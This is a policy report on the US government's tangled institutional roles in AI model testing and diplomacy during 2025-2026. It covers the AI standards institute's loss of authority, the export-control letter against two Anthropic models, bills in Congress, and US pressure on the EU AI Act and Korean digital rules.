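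The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. To make it possible, President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court within the Justice Department. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October, according to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. The court had found American protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* reports. A Lawfare commentary suggested that the judgment might be better evidence that Latombe's arguments were weak than that the agreement is strong.

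According to Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*, the General Court had noted that the Commission could suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law changed. The law changed less than ten months later, on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Commission had approved the framework partly because the FTC was independent. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection board asked the Commission in July to examine the problem.

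Officials on both sides still defend the agreement. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein, the Commerce Department's director for the framework, as seeing no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. His counterpart at the Commission mostly agreed. More than 3,700 organizations were taking part in November 2026, while Latombe's appeal was pending and Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a new challenge.

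This history offers some support for a standing contact. The two governments rebuilt their arrangement twice, and officials who knew the program and each other must have made that easier. But the contact did not make European privacy law less strict. American companies promised to follow principles acceptable to Europe, and an American president changed surveillance rules to satisfy European judges. A similar arrangement for AI would give American developers an easier way to comply with the AI Act, which is worth having but is much less than the trade groups asked for in March 2025.

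The US institute would also start from a weaker position than the Commerce Department did in 2000, because it has no enforcement partner like the FTC. A developer that leaves a voluntary testing agreement breaks no law. The government could perhaps copy the 2000 arrangement by having developers publicly promise to follow a testing standard, so that the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. The institute would then supply the standard and the FTC would enforce it, though European critics would raise the same doubts about the FTC's independence.

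The Commission has more freedom to accept an American method of testing AI models than to compromise on data protection. The EU's treaties require independent oversight of data protection, which the Commission can't bargain away, but no treaty prescribes how to test a model for hacking skills. However, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not let the Commission declare another country's rules adequate. The Commission could give weight to American test results case by case, but it could not exempt American developers from the Act because the US institute had tested their models without a change in the law.

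## Who speaks for the United States on AI

The argument for a single American contact depends on having an office that understands AI models and can also speak for the government. The United States did not have one in 2026. The US institute was still the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test a model, but it had to share the role of lead evaluator with the National Security Agency (NSA), which received the classified tests of hacking ability. The institute had almost no say in which foreign governments could test American models or what the United States would say about their laws.

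### The offices with a claim

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is a guide to the agencies that would handle AI talks between the United States and China. It divides the American work into five functions: testing models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and making the final political decision. No agency performs all five. The table lists the offices with the strongest claims in 2026.

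| Office | Its part in AI policy | Closest sense of "point of contact" |
|---|---|---|
| US institute (Commerce) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers | Front door; lead evaluator for unclassified tests |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Can require a license before a company gives foreigners access to a model | None, but it controls something foreign governments want |
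| National Security Agency | Runs the classified benchmark for hacking ability | Lead evaluator |
| Department of Energy | Runs classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Lead evaluator |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility for the classified benchmark; leads the trade talks with China that produced a planned AI dialogue | Foreign representative toward China |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Coordinates cyber policy; asked developers to hold models back from Britain | None officially |
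| Office of Science and Technology Policy (White House) | Helped write the AI Action Plan | None officially |
| State Department | States the American position on global AI governance | Foreign representative |
| US Trade Representative (USTR) | Negotiates over foreign technical rules | Foreign representative on trade |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy since October | None yet |

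According to Asia Society, the institute has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it can only make recommendations. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has pushed hard to lead on frontier models, but his office was built around defending networks. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is close to President Trump but has few staff to spare for AI. Asia Society calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap".

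The Energy Department comes closest to closing the gap, though only for nuclear and radiological weapons. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build such a weapon. They have also worked with the company on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests.

Nobody has settled which office's finding counts on whether a frontier model is safe, and in 2026 several offices tried to claim that role. Divided responsibility is normal in Washington, but in other fields officials can rely on one agency's finding. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and trade officials at other agencies can rely on that decision when they negotiate about drugs abroad.

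### How the institute lost ground between April and June

In April, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute. The White House forced him out four days into the job. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits. Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

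The White House was also gaining influence over the institute in another way around the same time. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official later said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to manage the institute jointly with him. The invitation came in about April, six months before the press reported any plan to move staff to the White House.

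The institute's role as the government's point of contact for AI companies still looked secure in early May, when NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Evaluators from other agencies could join the tests through the institute's task force, so a company could reach several agencies through one office.

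The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried, reports that White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order. The removal did not cancel the agreements, and Asia Society later counted all five developers among the institute's partners. But companies could reasonably wonder whether the institute was free to describe its own work.

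Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The three agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it.

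The institute takes part in this process only as a body that the security agencies coordinate with. Asia Society expects many companies to resist a classified evaluation. A developer that fails a classified test may find it hard to learn why, and it isn't allowed to discuss the result with customers or foreign regulators.

The institute had been testing frontier models before release throughout Trump's second term. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks this when it describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in such testing. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

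### The halt on publishing

The following week, Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. It could still test models and share the results inside the government. The White House had just published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the institute. OpenAI sided with the institute and talked to administration officials about preserving its power. David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI czar, worried instead that overzealous testing by any office would slow the release of new models.

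The halt seems hard to reconcile with what the institute has published since. It released its assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July, and NIST issued the draft guidance on uplift in November. NIST's page for the institute also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

The most likely explanation is that the halt covered only American models, or that officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. Assessing a Chinese model reveals no American company's secrets, and the results may suit the administration if the model trails the best American ones, as Kimi K3 did. This explanation holds whether the GLM-5.2 assessment came out before or after the June instruction.

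The halt was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order, and the deadline for the classified benchmark fell on 1 August. That month, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad given the uplift guidance, but it is probably right about assessments of American frontier models. Foreign regulators can therefore read American findings about Chinese models but not about the American models they are most likely to regulate.

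### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the letter to a scramble over the previous 24 hours. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Bessent about it.

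Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 30 June, after 18 days.

Commerce based the letter on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Treating access to a model as an export was new. Rasser cites an objection from a Harvard Law Review analysis that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner queries a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the letter before the month ended.

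The institute is in the same department as the export bureau but played only a small part. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on what the models could do, and that his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks, several business leaders and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and the institute again had only a minor role.

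The known chain of events runs from Amazon to the Treasury to the commerce secretary and does not include the institute, though the institute's results may have mattered more in private than outsiders could see. Anthropic had been giving the institute early access to its models since 2024, but it still received a letter that, by its account, gave no specific details of the security concern. An official point of contact is less useful to a company if other officials make the decisions that could close its business.

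### Whether foreign institutes lost access in June

The letter was broad enough to cover foreign governments' testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes it as suspending access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which would include most of the UK institute's staff. The exemption of 26 June does not seem to have helped them, because the partners Anthropic announced were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

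A foreign institute that used the ordinary service therefore lost access along with everyone else, while one with a special connection would have needed a license. Neither Anthropic nor the UK institute appears to have said publicly whether British testers kept such a connection or obtained a license during the 18 days.

The British testers probably did not lose much, because the June letter most likely interrupted only follow-up work. Transformer reports that the system card for the two models, the document in which Anthropic describes their abilities and risks, lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. The testers must have had access before the letter to find them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also describes Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, as the first Anthropic model that the UK institute did not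 test before release.

### Whom a foreign government has to ask

The British more clearly lost access in September, and the US institute does not seem to have made that decision either. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said that nobody outside the United States had the model, according to a letter by the UK institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

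Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and called this its policy for "every new frontier model". Weeks earlier, the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American reviewers had already finished reviewing it or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

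Britain regained its access in October after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The two institutes had a memorandum on joint testing, and their technical staff knew each other well, but neither was enough when the White House objected, and a minister had to persuade it to reverse its decision.

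Suppose an official in Seoul wants to know whether a new American model can break into a power company's network. The NSA may have a classified answer, and the US institute may have an unclassified one that it isn't free to publish. Korea's institute can test the model before release if the developer agrees, unless the National Cyber Director asks the developer to wait or the export bureau requires a license. To find out whether the US government would object to a new Korean reporting rule, the official has to ask the State Department or USTR.

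The US institute could help with all of this by sharing its test methods, explaining what a result means and finding the right person to call. But the Korean official could not treat its answer on access or on the reporting rule as the American position.

### The move toward the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. He was the third head of the institute to leave in roughly a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. In November, the institute still had none, and the head of NIST was also acting as its director.

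On 4 October, Trump announced another body with a claim to lead, the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office as the other leaders. The four report to Trump and Wiles. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, the State Department or USTR, the three agencies that would normally deal with foreign rules on American products.

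Clayton's force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The regulation it studies could include foreign laws, but the reported parts of the charter don't assign anyone to contest them. The charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the draft Great American AI Act, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

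A few days before the announcement, the heads of six technology companies had signed a one-page accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's reliance on "self-policing" with the June order, which set up government scrutiny of models before release. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and reviews by company boards. If companies can satisfy the president by hiring their own auditors, they have less need of the institute as their point of contact with the government, although a private auditor can't offer them classified information about threats.

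Under the new arrangements, the White House science adviser had until late November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the definition could change what existing AI laws cover if Congress adopted it.

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described a looser arrangement, in which staff were to report informally to a White House office. Their account is consistent with the plan but doesn't confirm that the three officials moved.

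Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others saw a chance for the institute, whose regular budget is only $10 million a year, to gain prominence and perhaps more money.

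The critics are right that the institute could lose its independence, but it had little left. The White House had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped publication while the institute still reported through the Commerce Department. The institute could also gain influence inside the government. If Fall had worked for Wiles in June, his staff's tests of Anthropic's models might have affected the decision.

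The same move would probably make the institute less convincing abroad, because its managers would also be setting AI policy for a president who opposes foreign regulation. European regulators would be dealing with an office that understood better what the White House wanted but had less freedom to share its findings.

### What Congress has proposed

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of the Great American AI Act is dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order. It would change the institute more than any other bill of that summer. Section 102 would authorize $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The institute could also charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

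The draft would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The institute would license private auditors to check whether the largest developers were adequately reducing catastrophic risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this role "quasi-regulatory" and values the power to write detailed rules for auditors, which he thinks no state could match. He also warns that a developer that hired a licensed auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

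The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would have the institute test models and share good practice with allies, and coordinate with "counterpart international institutions" so that research and testing standards are compatible across borders. The institute already does similar work in the Network. The summary of section 102 from Trahan's office does not mention resisting foreign regulation, which Lutnick added to the institute's duties in 2025.

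Obernolte and Trahan have not introduced the draft. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the draft's override of state laws too broad, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Bullock supports most of the federal framework but also considers the override too broad, and so opposes passing the draft.

A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further in Congress. It would write the institute's existing job into law and raise its budget to $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* appears to list it as H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June. Obernolte wanted $100 million in this bill too. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment and withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the institute would need. Transformer's sources instead say that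 a rule on spending limits stopped such amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. Kratsios told the committee in July that the institute could use more resources.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would also order a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. In talks about the bill, some lawmakers considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, Defense or State. A move to the State Department would put the testers beside American diplomats and bring the government closer to having a single representative abroad than anything else on this list. It would also put the institute further from the scientists who write standards at NIST. Transformer does not expect any such move soon.

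Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress were promoting in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

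Those powers apply to companies at home and would not authorize the regulator to represent the United States abroad. But whoever did represent the country could use the binding American tests in negotiations. Rasser proposes a security review agency for AI with its own emergency powers, protections against political and industry control, and a path toward mutual recognition with allies.

Only section 411 of the Great American AI Act would put American officials in charge of a large part of AI diplomacy by law. The energy secretary and the head of NIST would jointly lead federal work on international AI standards. They would form coalitions with like-minded governments, promote standards written by the private sector and argue for American ones. Coalition members would need advanced science and technology and would have to follow standards principles compatible with WTO rules. China could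 not join unless the Trade Representative certified that it complied with those rules.

Section 411 would not make the institute the country's representative abroad. The institute would have left NIST by then, so the draft would separate the two jobs that Lutnick combined in June 2025, testing models and promoting American interests in standards abroad. Under section 102, the institute would only support NIST's work in standards bodies, although the Cato Institute expected it to represent the country there. The coalitions would deal mainly with technical standards, research and cybersecurity. An American complaint about a fine under the AI Act or a South Korean reporting rule would still go through the State Department or USTR.

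## What has changed European and Asian rules so far

Since early 2025, the State Department, USTR, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department have pressed foreign governments over technology rules. During that time, the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, though it gave frontier developers no extra time. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the EU had strong reasons of its own. The US institute has no documented role in the pressure or the delay.

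### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split the law from a wider package on data and cybersecurity and fast-tracked it because duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before that date.

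| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, no change for new ones |
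| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take steps to support it |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No delay |

The Omnibus also reduces paperwork and penalties for small and medium-sized companies, and for somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps. OpenAI and Google are too big to qualify. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, and the Commission will write AI requirements for it under the EU's machinery law. That change matters more to European manufacturers than to OpenAI and Google.

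Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's larger enforcement role among the main changes. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including police, border control, courts and financial institutions.

An American company that sells a frontier model and a hiring tool built on it has until December 2027 to meet the duties for high-risk systems that apply to the tool. It gets no extra time for the model, and the Commission has been able to fine the company over the model since August 2026. The AI Office now supervises the tool as well as the model. That may spare the company from dealing with up to 27 national authorities, but it also gives the office a second reason to examine the company's work.

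### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

Late technical standards most directly explain the delay. For example, the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a harmonized standard should turn that into something a company can measure. Many of these standards were still unfinished when the Omnibus took effect, three years after the Commission asked for them. Companies were worried about the August 2026 deadline because they lacked standards and guidance, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

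The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The European Parliament and the member governments replaced that link with fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

The lack of standards also helps explain why frontier developers got no delay. They already had the Code of Practice, so they could not say they were still waiting for instructions.

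Some European governments also wanted a delay. Besliu (2025), in *What’s Driving the EU’s AI Act Shake-Up?*, reports that Denmark and Germany both asked for a one-year extension. Denmark also wanted a sweeping overhaul of the EU's digital rules, while Germany warned against altering the AI Act's structure or aims. The Netherlands thought clearer guidance on enforcement would help companies more than extra time.

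In July 2025, 56 European AI companies, including France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, publicly asked the Commission to pause and simplify parts of the Act. They wanted some of the same changes as the US government, but they compete with American developers and were concerned about their own costs. More than 120 civil society groups later urged the Commission to drop the Omnibus.

These companies joined a debate about European competitiveness that had begun before President Trump returned to office. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why the EU was falling behind economically. EU leaders called for action on his findings in October 2024 and for a "simplification revolution" on 8 November. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's Council of member governments, presents the Omnibus as part of the response.

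That second call came three days after Trump won the US election and before he took office in January, so his administration can't have started the simplification program. The program has since produced ten packages on subjects from farming to defense. In September 2025, Draghi himself called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a similar change of mood in Canada and Singapore as well as the EU, with allied governments hoping AI will revive slow economies. Governments that wanted economic growth had their own reason to regulate AI less, which makes it harder to attribute the European delay to American pressure.

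There is some direct evidence of American influence on the Omnibus. In early November 2025, a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act (The Irish Times, *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*, 2025). According to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025), the Financial Times report described intense pressure from large technology companies and the US government. The next week, a Commission spokesperson insisted that "the US will not decide on our simplification agenda".

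Neither statement is strong evidence about American influence. The unnamed official confirmed that the two sides had talked but did not credit the Americans with any particular change, and the Commission would probably have denied American influence whether or not there was any. American companies were also lobbying on their own behalf. In October 2025, the trade association CCIA launched a campaign to simplify the EU's whole digital rulebook.

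The content of the Omnibus is better evidence. Relief aimed mainly at American frontier developers would have delayed or reduced the duties on general-purpose models, and the EU did neither. It would probably have delayed the high-risk duties even without American pressure, because the standards would still have been late. The pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but the public evidence is too limited to say how much.

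### What American officials did about European rules

The table lists the main American actions and who took them. Only three were specifically about AI rules.

| Date | Who acted | Action | Specifically about AI rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance | Warned against excessive regulation in a speech in Paris | Yes |
| April 2025 | US Mission to the EU (State Department) | Sent a letter against the draft Code of Practice and the AI Act | Yes |
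| August 2025 | White House, Commerce and USTR | Agreed a joint statement with the EU on trade | No |
| November 2025 | Commerce and USTR | Offered lower steel and aluminum tariffs for looser digital rules | No |
| December 2025 | USTR | Threatened European service companies | No |
| March 2026 | USTR | Listed the AI Act as a trade barrier | Yes |
| July 2026 | President Trump | Announced a trade investigation into EU fines | No |
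| September 2026 | Justice Department | Asked to support the social media company X in an EU court | No |

Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. A witness for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later described the speech to Congress as a call to focus on AI's opportunities and a warning to governments that needlessly restrict it in the name of safety. On the same day as the speech, the Commission adopted a work program that dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Officials must have prepared the program before they heard Vance speak, so the timing does not show that his speech caused the change.

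The State Department made the most specific demand. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in April. A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome. The Mission also asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act until it had dealt with American concerns.

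The Commission agreed to neither request. Agence Europe reported its response under the headline *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The Code came out in July instead of on 2 May, but an official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had received several requests for a longer consultation, some of which may have come from Americans.

Lobbying may have weakened the text before the Mission wrote its letter. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act feared the Commission was considering weakening it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. A critical report that Euronews covered in April blamed company lobbying. It said that publishers, smaller firms and civil society groups had little access to the drafting, and that in workshops they could mostly just upvote questions with emojis.

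The trade talks gave American officials more to bargain with. Under the joint statement of 21 August 2025, most European goods face an American tariff of no more than 15%, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also promised not to adopt network usage fees, which would make companies such as Google and Netflix pay European telecom operators for carrying their traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act.

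In June, Lutnick told the US institute to counter foreign AI regulation. In November, he pursued the same goal himself in Brussels, where he and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, offered to lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum if the EU loosened its digital rules. The Commission had already proposed the Omnibus by then.

USTR turned to threats the following month, after the EU fined X €120 million under its Digital Services Act, a law on online content. Observador's *Washington ameaça UE com retaliações se regulamentação digital europeia não evoluir* (2025) reports that USTR threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services and named European companies that do well in America, including Capgemini and Mistral. USTR said it would respond the same way to other countries that copied the EU's approach.

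### The dispute in 2026

American pressure grew in 2026, but most of it concerned online platforms. In February, a State Department press office confirmed that a senior official, Michael Rigas, would visit Brussels to discuss digital rules, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). On 31 March, USTR (2026) published its yearly report on foreign trade barriers. In *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”*, a critical review for the consumer group Public Citizen, St. Louis (2026) notes that the report lists the AI Act, as it did in 2025. The 2026 report also added AI policies from five other jurisdictions, mostly because those policies support local AI industries.

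Greer described talks with the Commission about the Digital Markets Act in April as happening "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes him and recommends preparing a trade investigation in case the talks fail. The Commission fined Google €890 million under that law on 23 July.

Trump announced an investigation the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He relied on section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other penalties against foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce, including services. Twenty-five Republican members of Congress had just asked him to take such action. InfoCom's *Επιστολή 25 βουλευτών ζητά εμπορική αντίδραση των ΗΠΑ για τον DMA* (2026) quotes the Commission's reply that the EU has a sovereign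 right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

Section 301 is powerful partly because the penalties can fall on companies that have nothing to do with the dispute. The trade consultant Yan Guangpu makes a similar point in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the EU fined an American developer €500 million, for example, a 10% tariff on €5 billion of European cars and wine would cost about as much. Winemakers who have never used a frontier model would then have a reason to complain to their governments about the AI Act.

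The United States does not seem to have used this power against EU digital rules yet. On 28 November, a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation. The Justice Department instead asked the EU's General Court in September to let it support X's challenge to the fine, Lee reports in *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge*.

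The best evidence that American threats have worked concerns how strictly the EU enforces its rules, not what the rules require. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* summarizes a September 2026 Financial Times report that tariff threats had for 18 months influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies. "We are not stupid," one European official told the newspaper, explaining that the EU avoided needless provocation over technology.

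Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure kept Brussels from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true, because the Commission can open a case and still move slowly or choose a smaller fine. The Commission could be equally cautious in AI Act cases, and the AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real test. American officials could then influence how strictly the Act is enforced against American developers without any change to its text.

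### European rules that survived or became stricter

The AI Office received its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. ComplexDiscovery noted in late June that the Omnibus had not changed that date. The Mission had asked the EU in April 2025 to pause the entire Act, but it won essentially no concessions on the rules that matter most to frontier developers.

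Legislators also made parts of the Omnibus stricter than the Commission had proposed. They shortened the extra time allowed for marking AI-generated content and added the ban on sexual deepfakes. Musk's company xAI had been at the center of a scandal over such images in early 2026, so some American developers had a direct interest in that ban.

Outside AI, the Commission was preparing to propose limits on children's use of social media in September 2026, although the Trump administration opposed such restrictions. The proposal would keep children under 13 off these platforms and give teenagers access in stages. It is milder than the age limit of 16 that Britain, Australia and Indonesia have adopted or considered. Townhall complains that a European Parliament committee took up amendments in November that could allow network usage fees, despite the EU's 2025 promise.

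American pressure may still have had effects that these cases don't show. The EU might have written a stricter Code or imposed larger fines without it, and a government that quietly drops a bill leaves little evidence of why. USTR's December threat was meant to deter countries that had not yet acted, so its effect would be particularly hard to see.

### South Korea's trade talks

South Korea has a binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, and a trade deal with the United States that covers digital rules. In October 2025, Washington agreed to lower its tariffs on Korean goods from 25% to 15% in return for $350 billion of Korean investment. In a joint fact sheet the next month, the two governments committed to ensure that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services. They mentioned platform regulation and network usage fees, but not the AI Basic Act.

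USTR has handled most of the dispute since then. Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, spent four days in Washington in July, according to 박 (2026), in *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*. He met Greer, ten members of Congress and representatives of Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm. He told the companies that Korea's digital laws do not single out any country or firm.

The companies' main complaint is about the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), in *South Korea’s Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, calculated that the commission's average penalty for an American company from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the average for a Korean one. The ratio falls to three when cases about abuse of a dominant position are excluded. The gap doesn't prove bias, because American firms in Korea include some of the world's largest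 companies, and competition fines generally rise with sales.

The American complaint about AI is narrower. St. Louis reports that USTR objected to Korean government procurement norms and to Japanese subsidies for domestic AI. American trade officials could therefore care more about a Korean hospital buying a chatbot than about the safety duties of the company that trained the model.

Korea has softened its AI Basic Act for now by promising not to fine anyone under it for at least a year. The promise also covers Korean companies, and there is no public sign that it came from the trade talks. American pressure is more likely to have slowed Korea's proposed platform law. In October 2026, Nicastro and colleagues still wanted Korean policymakers to reconsider giving the Fair Trade Commission more power over platforms, and CCIA's *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation* followed on 2 November.

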